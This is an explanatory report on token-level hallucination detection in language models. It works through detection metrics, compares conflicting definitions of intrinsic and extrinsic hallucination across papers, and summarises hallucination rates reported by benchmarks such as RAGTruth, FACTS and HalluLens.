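# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in token-level detection for language models

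## What does a token-level hallucination detector do?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text that sometimes misreports a document the user supplied or misstates facts about the world. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations. Many automatic hallucination detectors give a single result for a whole answer. A token-level detector gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for how likely it is to be part of a hallucination.

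### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match words, but a twelve-word German title in the book splits into 27 tokens. Starting from a text called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, without comparing any statement with evidence.

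The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the latest token (*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, 2025). Attention brings in the earlier text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes it as weighing how much each preceding token matters for the prediction. People who build detectors can use attention weights as a rough indication of how much a word in the answer drew on a document in the prompt, and they can feed hidden states to a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The simplest probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is a token's hidden state, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

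A language model's answer can draw on two stores of information. One is parametric knowledge, which is what the model's weights retained from predicting tokens in a very large body of text during training. An answer that relies only on this is a closed-book answer. The other is a source, meaning text in the prompt that the answer should be based on. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a document store and places them in the prompt as the source. RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models still add groundless content when the right documents are in the prompt.

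### The task and its metrics

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a compact formal statement. Take a prompt x and an answer y with n tokens. A detector H returns one score per token:

H(x, y) = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), with each sᵢ between 0 and 1.

A higher score means a token is more likely to be hallucinated. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the detector flags every token that scores above it. Consecutive flagged tokens form a span. To test the detector, annotators (people or a stronger model) label each token 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if not, and the tester compares the scores with these labels. Some researchers use different labels. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses three, for a token that begins a hallucinated span, one inside it and one outside it, so that the detector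 also has to learn the span's boundaries.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic goes. A user supplies a document stating that a certain bridge opened in 1931 and carries two railway lines. The model's answer has ten tokens, if each word counts as one:

| Token | The | bridge | opened | in | 1931 | and | carries | four | railway | lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
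| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags four tokens: "1931", "carries", "four" and "railway".

- Precision is the share of flagged tokens that carry the label 1. Here that is 2 of 4, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of tokens labelled 1 that the detector flags: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.57.

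Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the threshold. With the same detector, lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches "lines", which raises precision to 0.60, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.75.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. "Four" and "railway" score above all seven sound tokens, and "lines" scores above five, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. This is much higher than the F1 of 0.57, although both are computed from the same ten scores.

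The gap matters more in real data, where hallucinated tokens are rare. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, counted transitions in RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinated spans. A hallucinated token came right after about 0.4% of sound tokens and about 91% of hallucinated ones, which implies that somewhat under one token in twenty is hallucinated. With so many sound tokens, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones while barely lowering AUROC. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, is more sensitive to these false flags. When Furumai and colleagues scored tokens in RAGTruth's question-answering portion using Llama-3.1-8B, their detector beat an older probe by 0.93 to 0.89 in AUROC and by 0.57 to 0.39 in average precision.

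Papers can also differ in the unit they count. *SOPO* (2026) computes precision and recall over characters, so a long word counts more than a short one. Character-level F1 and token-level F1 are different measurements, even when papers call both span-level.

### Answer, claim, span and token

A detector could judge the bridge answer at any of four levels. Flagging the whole answer shows the reader that something in it is wrong, but not which part. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for span detection, acknowledges that this helps with screening, but a reader who discards the flagged answer loses the correct opening date along with the wrong number of lines.

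Claim-level checking splits the answer into statements that can be true or false (the bridge opened in 1931; the bridge carries four railway lines) and tests each one. The usual test is entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. A model trained for this labels each claim as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, where neutral means the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Span-level detection marks the stretch of text at fault, which might be "four railway lines" or only "four", and annotators often disagree about where the span should end. Token-level detection scores each token, and neighbouring flagged tokens can be joined into spans.

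Claims and spans give different information, as an example from *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) shows. The source describes enoki as a mushroom cultivated in China, but the answer has it cultivated in *northern* China. Their system splits the answer into statements of increasing detail and checks each one. "Cultivated in China" passes, "cultivated in northern China" fails, and the system marks "northern", the one word that the failing statement added. A claim checker alone might have rejected the whole statement, while a span detector alone might have found "northern" without recording which proposition had failed. However, if splitting drops a date or a qualifier, the checker tests a statement that the answer never made.

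Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a study of how detection benchmarks differ, that local predictions can be combined into a verdict on the whole answer, but that this verdict doesn't locate the errors without a further step. The common way to combine the predictions is to take the maximum score. The bridge answer then scores 0.90, enough to reject it, but someone who sees only the 0.90 cannot tell whether the date or the number of lines is wrong.

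A detector can pool its token scores into one score for the whole answer, but if it takes the maximum, one stray high score is enough to flag a long and otherwise sound answer. Furumai and colleagues used the maximum and compared the result with detectors built to judge whole answers. On RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B, their answer-level AUROC was 0.91, against 0.88 for the best rival. On HalluRAG, a second set of RAG answers, with Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.85 against 0.89. They suspect that judging a whole answer requires signals that no single token carries. AUROC over answers and AUROC over tokens measure different abilities, so a good figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

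### Where a token gets its label

A token on its own has no truth value, so its label depends on the claim it belongs to. In the false claim "The bridge carries four railway lines", for example, "four" is labeled a hallucination because the bridge does not carry four lines. Every token-level dataset therefore reflects a decision about which tokens in a false claim to label as hallucinated.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) label entities such as names, dates and citations, and give each token the label of the entity that contains it. They acknowledge that this marks too many tokens, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so they adjust the training of their probe so that one high-scoring token inside a bad span is enough. Errors in the relation between entities are harder to label this way.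 "Charles Darwin wrote *Middlemarch*" names a real man and a real novel but links them incorrectly, and an annotator could defensibly mark the author, the title or the whole sentence.

Because tokens inherit their span's label, tokens that differ greatly in how hard they are to detect also get the same label. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested simple measures of the model's uncertainty at each token, using RAGTruth answers from four open models. For the first token of a hallucinated span, the better measures reached an AUROC near 0.8. For later tokens in the same span, every measure fell to slightly above 0.5, close to guessing. A plausible reason is that the first token constrains the rest, so once the model has written "four", "railway lines" follows easily. Median spans in their data were six to eight tokens long, so most of the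 tokens labelled 1 were the later, harder ones. Trained detectors do far better over all tokens than these simple measures, but a single token-level score can still average over tokens of very unequal difficulty.

### What people want token scores for

The simplest use is highlighting. A reader sees the doubtful words in colour, checks those, and keeps the rest.

A more ambitious use is to stop a bad answer while the model is still writing it. A probe suits this because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They halted Llama-3.3-70B whenever any token's score passed a threshold and replaced the answer with an admission that it didn't know. Without halting, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Halting raised that accuracy, but a meaningful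 cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues call impractical.

Detectors can also be slow to raise an alarm. An AUROC over all tokens does not measure this delay, the share of hallucinations caught at a given threshold, or the number of false alarms per answer. Itkin measured how many tokens pass between the start of the first hallucinated span and the alarm, for detectors that see only the text so far. With thresholds set to allow one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens, the best detectors caught under a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Hallucinated spans in this data average about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm arrives as the span is ending. The answers average around 120 tokens, so this threshold already allows roughly one false alarm per clean answer.

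The third use is targeted correction, for which the evidence is modestly encouraging. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct maths problems it had got wrong. It repaired 16.9% of them when told only that its answer was incorrect, 19.9% when the detector's suspect passages were marked in the text, and 20.3% when the true error locations were marked. Marking the detector's passages therefore helped nearly as much as marking the true locations, but each improved the repair rate by only about three percentage points. Most of the failures came from the model's inability to fix an error even when its location was marked.

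### Relative to what?

The formula H(x, y) omits the source used to check the answer. In the bridge example, the labels came from comparing the answer with the user's document. Suppose the document misprinted the opening year, which was really 1932, and engineers have since added two more railway lines. The answer's "four railway lines" then contradicts the document but is true, while "1931" matches the document but is the answer's only factual error. Labeling the answer against the facts instead of the document leaves the detector's scores unchanged, but lowers its precision from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises its recall from 0.67 to 1.

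Content is *unfaithful* if the source contradicts or does not support it, whether or not it is true. Content is *non-factual* if it is false or unsupported by the best available knowledge of the world, whatever the source says. "Four railway lines" is now unfaithful but true, while "1931" is faithful but non-factual. Much of the literature tries to capture this difference with the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but papers disagree on what they mean. Belikova and Rykov write the detector as a function of the prompt, the answer and the evidence, which may be a supplied source, retrieved passages or the state of world knowledge at a given date. A score of 0.90 on the word "four" means little until we know which evidence it was checked against.

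## What do "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean, and why do papers disagree?

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination come from research on summarisation, where every answer has a source to check it against. When language models took on tasks with no source, researchers extended the terms in different ways. As a result, a detail that appears in a summary but not in its source is extrinsic under a 2020 definition and intrinsic under a 2025 definition.

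### Sorting errors by where the material came from

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span that the article does not support. Paraphrases of the article and inferences from it don't count as hallucinations. Under their definitions, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or concepts from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article does not contain.

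Their main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that Khan had held the office, so the span is intrinsic. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith". No Nigel appears in the article, so "Nigel" is extrinsic. So is "2016", the year of the election, which is also missing from the article. One system and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary both added it correctly.

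This scheme classifies spans as intrinsic or extrinsic regardless of whether they contradict the source or are true. "Nigel" contradicts the article and is extrinsic, while the span about Khan having been mayor is intrinsic, though the article leaves open whether he ever was. Maynez and colleagues call a span that is true but absent from the source a "factual hallucination", and it can be of either kind. For example, "President Obama" would be a true intrinsic hallucination in a summary of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. Maynez and colleagues considered true additions acceptable if they make a better summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

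They also assumed the articles were accurate. Annotators judging factuality could consult Wikipedia and Google, but they were told to mark a summary as non-factual if it contradicted the article. Faithful summaries were counted as factual without being checked. This is a reasonable shortcut for BBC news, but it meant the study could not record errors in a source.

### Sorting errors by contradiction

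Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept the two terms but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose the source reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. Ji and colleagues stress that an extrinsic hallucination can be true and even helpful, although most researchers treat it with caution.

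Both London examples switch categories under this test. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because it contradicts the article, and "Former London mayor" becomes extrinsic. The change is easy to miss because Ji and colleagues present their categories as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, and because the two tests often agree. They agree whenever an addition brings in new material or a contradiction reuses the source's own terms.

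The contradiction test suits automatic checking better, because its two kinds of hallucination match the "contradiction" and "neutral" labels of an entailment model. Sorting by origin can require guessing where an error came from. For example, one of the London summaries named a "Zac Goldwin", which Maynez and colleagues label extrinsic, although it looks like a garbled "Zac Goldsmith" and so might seem to misuse material from the article.

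The 2022 survey is less definite about what counts as a source. In summarisation, the source is the document; in some other tasks, it is a data table; and in dialogue, it is the earlier conversation, sometimes with supplied background knowledge. For question answering, Ji and colleagues report that researchers mostly study intrinsic hallucination with "world knowledge" as the source. But if the source is the world, every factual error contradicts it, and there is no difference between unfaithful and non-factual. Elsewhere in the survey, they defend that difference by following Maynez and colleagues in measuring factuality against the world, and reject an earlier usage that measured it against the source.

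### Factuality and faithfulness

People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, so definitions of hallucination that assume a source don't apply. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "hallucination" used to mean text that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, but that with large language models it came to cover any departure from fact.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, responded with a different pair of categories. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, or nobody can verify it against them. Their examples are the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, and the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination takes one of three forms:

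- Instruction inconsistency: a user asks the model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model answers the question.
- Context inconsistency: the supplied passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

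Not all of these categories suit token-level detection. In the mountain-range example, an annotator can mark the words at fault. But if a model is asked for a translation and instead replies "The capital of France is Paris", the whole reply is at fault even though no individual token is wrong.

The Nile example is a contradiction, but Huang and colleagues also count unsupported additions as context inconsistency. They mention a model that assumes a nurse is a woman when the supplied text gives no gender. Under their definitions, a span can be both kinds of hallucination at once, as a false addition to a summary would be.

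They also restate the older terms in two ways. Their introduction defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that cannot be verified from the source. A few pages later, they define it as output that cannot be verified from the source "or external knowledge bases". Under the second definition, a true addition that an encyclopedia confirms is not extrinsic, although Ji and colleagues explicitly counted true additions as extrinsic.

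The split between factuality and faithfulness is still current: *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the top level of its classification.

### Training data as a reference

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, brought the older words back with new meanings. HalluLens is a benchmark for hallucination, and its first two authors had both worked on the 2022 survey. They define the terms as follows:

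- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. Either it contradicts the input or the input does not support it.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.
- Factuality is correctness against an outside authority. A factual error is not in itself a hallucination.

Bang and colleagues therefore class unsupported additions as intrinsic, whereas Ji and colleagues called them extrinsic. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" mainly for closed-book answers. The definitions also differ on memorised text. Ji and colleagues counted a private email address reproduced from the training data as a hallucination, because the address is not in the source. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, an answer that agrees with the training data is not an extrinsic hallucination.

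*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also uses the training data in its definition. It classifies a correct statement as a factual hallucination if no training example supports it, on the grounds that the model has reached a true answer through a faulty process. In symbols, x ⊭ s for every training example x, where s is the statement and ⊭ means "does not support". Read literally, this condition also covers a sound conclusion that a model draws by combining two training documents, since neither document supports it alone.

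An example from Huang and colleagues shows how much the meanings of the labels have changed. A user asks for a summary of a news item about a Dr Kim publishing a paper on quantum computing. The model's summary describes the author as "Dr. Kim from South Korea", but the item gives no nationality.

| Scheme | Label for "from South Korea" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | The material is not in the item |
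| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic | The item neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness hallucination (context inconsistency) | It departs from the supplied text |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | The input does not support it |
| Plain factuality | Depends on Dr Kim | It is an error only if Dr Kim comes from somewhere else |

If the training data don't support the claim either, it is extrinsic as well as intrinsic under the HalluLens definitions, which overlap.

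### Looser and reversed uses

Other papers mix these schemes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucination as contradicting the input, but also includes a summary that gives someone's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975, an error that a reader can spot without any source. Its extrinsic category includes conflicts with the training data, additions that the input doesn't support, and things that don't exist. Cossio acknowledges that the field is still working out its categories.

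Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use wording close to that of the 2022 survey, but in their example, a model with no source to consult names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. They call this error intrinsic because it contradicts the "ground truth", a reference answer that the model never saw. Under the HalluLens definitions, it would be extrinsic. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, define extrinsic hallucination by the training data, as HalluLens does, but credit the definition to Ji and colleagues, who define it differently.

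*Unmasking Hallucinations* (Kurra, Ruksana and Vishal, 2026) sorts errors by cause. It calls an error intrinsic if what the model learned doesn't match the facts, and extrinsic if the model lacked access to outside knowledge it needed. A wrong date could have either cause, and an annotator who sees only the answer can't tell which.

*Token-Level Truth* reverses the two terms completely, which makes it the most confusing case for someone choosing a detector. It introduces HaluGate, a token-level detector from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models. In its opening example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889, and the model answers 1950. *Token-Level Truth* calls this an extrinsic hallucination. It calls an error intrinsic when no tool has supplied anything to check the answer against, such as a wrong birth year for Einstein.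 An engineer who wants to catch closed-book errors, and who has learned from Bang and colleagues to call them extrinsic, could pick HaluGate because it targets "extrinsic" hallucinations, even though it cannot check closed-book answers.

Papers disagree partly because "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean "from inside" and "from outside" without specifying inside or outside of what. Maynez and colleagues use "intrinsic" for material that comes from inside the document, while vLLM uses it for errors that come from inside the model, with no outside text involved.

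*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, in a form that the user can observe. It attributes the differences between earlier definitions to the world each uses as a reference, such as a document or a knowledge base, and to how each handles conflicts. It argues that every evaluation should state which reference it assumes. Differences in reference and conflict handling explain most of the disagreement, but Maynez and colleagues and Kurra and colleagues can agree with everyone else about the reference and still classify errors differently, because they sort them by where they came from.

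### Two questions and four cells

It is simpler to ask separately whether the source supports each span and whether the span is true. As defined earlier, a span is "unfaithful" if the source does not support it and "non-factual" if it is not true. From here on, this report uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" only with the name of the scheme they belong to.

| | True in the world | False or unverifiable |
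|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Faithful and factual | Faithful but non-factual |
| **The source does not support it** | Unfaithful but factual | Unfaithful and non-factual |

The bottom row contains both contradictions and unsupported additions. For a closed-book answer, only the columns apply.

Hajji and colleagues give an example that belongs in the lower left cell. The supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model correctly answers 1998. They argue from this example that the split between factuality and faithfulness is inadequate, because it would treat any correct answer as faithful. That objection doesn't work against Huang and colleagues, who judge context inconsistency against the supplied text. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, "1998" is a faithfulness hallucination but not a factuality one.

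### The Sydney Harbour Bridge, span by span

Suppose a user supplies a short text about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. It gives the opening year as 1923, which is wrong (the bridge opened in 1932), and the span of the arch as 503 metres, which is right. It contains nothing about trains or building materials. In reality the bridge carries trains and is made of steel. Five spans that might turn up in a model's answer get these labels:

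| Span in the answer | Cell of the grid | Maynez and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Plain factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | Faithful but non-factual | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Error |
| "1932" | Unfaithful but factual (contradiction) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Correct |
| "530 metres" | Unfaithful and non-factual (contradiction) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Error |
| "carries trains" | Unfaithful but factual (unsupported addition) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Correct |
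| "built of aluminium" | Unfaithful and non-factual (unsupported addition) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic and extrinsic | Error |

"1923" repeats the source's mistake. Both hallucination schemes accept it, because the source supports it, and only the factuality rule catches it.

"1932" corrects the mistake. Like "Nigel", it is not in the document, so it is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues. By their definition it is also a factual hallucination, since it is true. But their instructions told annotators to mark anything that contradicted the document as non-factual, so annotators would mark the right year as non-factual and the wrong year as factual. For Bang and colleagues, "1932" is intrinsic because it contradicts the input, no matter how many training documents contain the correct date.

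An annotator might call "530 metres" intrinsic in the 2020 sense, because it could be a garbled version of the source's 503, but "Zac Goldwin" is a close precedent for calling it extrinsic. A clear intrinsic error in that sense would be "the arch spans 1923 metres", which attaches one of the source's own numbers to the wrong thing. Under the HalluLens rules, "530 metres" is only intrinsic, because the input refutes it. It presumably conflicts with the training data too, but a hallucination is extrinsic under those rules only if the input neither supports nor refutes it.

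The source neither supports nor contradicts "carries trains" or "built of aluminium". A large model's training data will almost certainly contain the fact that trains cross the bridge, so "carries trains" is only intrinsic under the HalluLens rules. The training data presumably contain no support for "built of aluminium", so that span meets both definitions.

These labels apply to whole spans, but some tokens in a span can be harmless, as in the earlier "born in 2002" example. Other examples are "metres" in "530 metres" and "built of" in "built of aluminium". None of the schemes specifies whether such tokens should get the span's label.

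A perfect source-checking detector would flag every span except "1923". A perfect fact-checker would flag "1923", "530 metres" and "built of aluminium". They would disagree on three of the five spans, though neither would have made a mistake.

### Is training data a good reference?

Without the source, the HalluLens labels for the bridge change. "1932" and "carries trains" are no longer hallucinations, and "1923", "530 metres" and "built of aluminium" are extrinsic if the training data don't support them. The factuality rule marks the same three spans as errors. For closed-book answers, the two rules therefore differ only where the training data are wrong, out of date or missing the relevant facts.

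Bang and colleagues think those cases matter, mainly because the truth is hard to use as a reference. It changes and people dispute it, whereas a model's training data and prompt are fixed by the time it answers. One of their examples is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ends in 2023 will name Tokyo, which matches what it learned but has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024. Another example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its reference answer on cannabis is that recreational use is illegal everywhere in Asia. That answer became outdated when Thailand decriminalised the drug after the benchmark came out, though Thailand has since reversed course.

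The distinction also matters when choosing a fix. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can supply facts the model never learned. A developer who sees a false answer would want to know whether the model failed to learn something in its training data or learned something false from it.

The HalluLens definition is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that these data are vast and often opaque, and they use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that every major model has trained on it. This can wrongly flag claims as hallucinations in two ways. A model may have learned a true fact from some other text, and if Wikipedia lacks it, the benchmark counts it as a hallucination. When annotators checked 500 claims from model answers, they could not verify 5% of them in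 Wikipedia. A model may also have learned a popular myth from the web. The myth is not a hallucination under the HalluLens definition, since support from any part of the training data is enough, but a check against Wikipedia will mark it as one.

So in practice, much of the benchmark is close to an ordinary factuality test with Wikipedia as the authority. Bang and colleagues partly concede this. They suggest that SimpleQA, which draws about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, could serve as a proxy for extrinsic hallucination if testers interpreted its scores differently. They also found that SimpleQA ranks models in much the same order as their own short-answer test.

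One of their tasks shows that an answer is unsupported without a search of the training data. They mix words from real names of species and medicines to produce new names, check a database to confirm that these don't exist, and ask the model to describe the made-up species or medicine. Any description is unsupported because no training text describes something that was just made up.

The HalluLens definition also makes token-level labels depend on which model wrote the text. If two models write the same sentence in reply to the same prompt, but only one was trained on a page that supports it, the sentence is an extrinsic hallucination only when the other model writes it. A set of labelled answers from one model would therefore need relabelling before anyone could use it to test a detector on another model's text. Annotators can label text "unfaithful" or "non-factual" without knowing which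 model wrote it, by checking the source and good reference works. The HalluLens definition is most useful to developers who can search their own training data, since they can find out whether a model got something wrong despite being trained on the right answer.

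## Which tasks produce which kind of hallucination, and how often?

The task determines which errors are possible, because a model can be unfaithful to a source only when it has one. A summary can contradict its article or add claims that aren't in it, while a closed-book answer, which has no source, can only be wrong about the world. Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to 97%, depending on the model, the difficulty of the questions, and whether the researchers counted claims or whole answers.

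### Summaries

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries contain claims that the source articles don't support. The systems they tested are long out of date, but their numbers are still useful, mainly because they also examined summaries written by people.

Three trained annotators read 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic systems and one from the BBC journalist. The annotators marked the words that the article did not support and used the 2020 definitions to label them as intrinsic (misused material from the article) or extrinsic (material from outside it). A summary was counted only if all three annotators gave at least one word the same label.

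| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four systems | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists added outside material slightly more often than the systems did. Their sentence introduces the article and often contains a fact that the body doesn't repeat, so an addition isn't necessarily an error. Systems trained on such sentences learn to add facts too.

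But when annotators judged whether the unfaithful system summaries were true, they found that over 90% of the systems' additions (the extrinsic hallucinations) were erroneous. This figure may be a little high, because annotators gave one verdict per summary, so a true addition could be counted as erroneous if the same summary contained a false detail. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

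### Passages, business records and news

The standard collection of unfaithful answers from large language models comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*. It covers three tasks, each with a source in the prompt:

- Question answering: 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved web passages. The prompt tells the model to use only the passages, or to reply that it can't answer.
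- Data-to-text: 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp. The model writes an overview from a structured record (parking, reservations, Wi-Fi and so on) and up to three customer reviews.
- Summarisation: 943 news articles.

Six models each answered every prompt: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. That gave 17,790 answers. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each one, and a third reviewed the answer if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the spans 78.8% of the time. They gave each span one of four labels:

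| Label | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Reservations: false | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | Takeout: true | Takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | "Amazing happy hour" | Happy hour daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

This report calls a "conflict" a contradiction and "baseless information" an unsupported addition. The distinction between evident and subtle seems unclear, because invented happy hour times seem at least as blatant as an invented delivery service.

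The next table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated span. All six models date from 2023, so these rates don't describe current models.

| Task | All six models | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 29.1% | 4.9% | 38.2% |
| Data-to-text | 68.6% | 28.1% | 92.7% |
| Summarisation | 29.8% | 7.8% | 65.4% |
| All tasks | 43.1% | 13.7% | 65.9% |

Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering. A likely reason is that three passages often cover only part of a question, and the model fills the gap from parametric knowledge. Annotators marked 29% of the hallucinated spans in question answering as possibly true, compared with 10% in data-to-text and 8% in summaries, which fits this explanation. Niu and colleagues still count these spans as hallucinations, arguing that RAG applications usually instruct models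 not to state facts without support.

Data-to-text has the highest rate, partly because models misread structured fields such as times and attributes, and partly because of a labelling rule. When a field was empty, some models wrote that the business lacked the feature. Niu and colleagues labelled this as baseless information because an empty field means "unknown". Such spans make up 18% of all hallucinated spans in the task, but 59% of GPT-4's. If it is reasonable to read an empty Wi-Fi field as "no Wi-Fi", GPT-4 did far better at this task than the table suggests.

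The gap between tasks also depends on whether one counts answers or words. Data-to-text answers are more than twice as likely as question-answering answers to contain a hallucination, but hallucinated words make up about the same share of the average answer in *SHAM-Bench*, which includes RAGTruth's test portion (4.0% in data-to-text and 4.1% in question answering). Presumably a misread field often makes only a word or two wrong, while an unsupported explanation can run for a whole clause.

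### Translation and paraphrase

In translation, the reference is the original text. Translations can contradict it or add unsupported content, just as summaries can, but a true addition is harder to excuse in a translation, which should carry the same content as the original. The same goes for paraphrase.

*SHAM-Bench* includes 479 translations from a 2021 dataset, in which 13.6% of words are hallucinated on average. That dataset also contains summaries by the four systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, in which 46.6% of words are hallucinated, compared with 3.0% in RAGTruth's summaries. The type of task is therefore a poor guide to the hallucination rate. *SHAM-Bench* attributes the variation to differences in models and annotation guidelines, and one-sentence BBC summaries are also especially prone to hallucination.

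### Long documents and newer models

For more recent models, the main test of faithfulness is FACTS Grounding, from Google. As *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes it, each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and calls for a long answer. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't fulfil the request, then pass the rest only if the document fully supports them. In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for 15 models on a second version with better judges. They also gave the models 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers are on Wikipedia, chosen because open models found them hard. These are some of the accuracy scores:

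| Model | Supplied document | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't give hallucination rates, because an answer can fail the document test by ignoring the request, and a model loses a point on the closed-book test when it responds that it doesn't know. Still, the best model failed about a quarter of the document prompts.

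The models also rank very differently in the two columns. OpenAI's o3 came fourth of 15 on closed-book questions and fourteenth on documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on closed-book questions but 5 points lower on documents. A low rate of one kind of hallucination is therefore weak evidence of a low rate of the other.

### Short answers from memory

For one of the HalluLens tasks, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and put them to 13 models from 2024. They used the pages as the reference and scored refusals separately from wrong answers.

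GPT-4o was wrong in 45% of the answers it gave and Llama-3.1-405B in 27%, but Llama refused 57% of the questions, while GPT-4o refused 4%. Of all questions, GPT-4o answered 43% wrongly and 53% correctly, while Llama answered 12% wrongly and 32% correctly. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Most models were also wrong more often on questions from obscure pages, meaning those less central in the network of links between pages.

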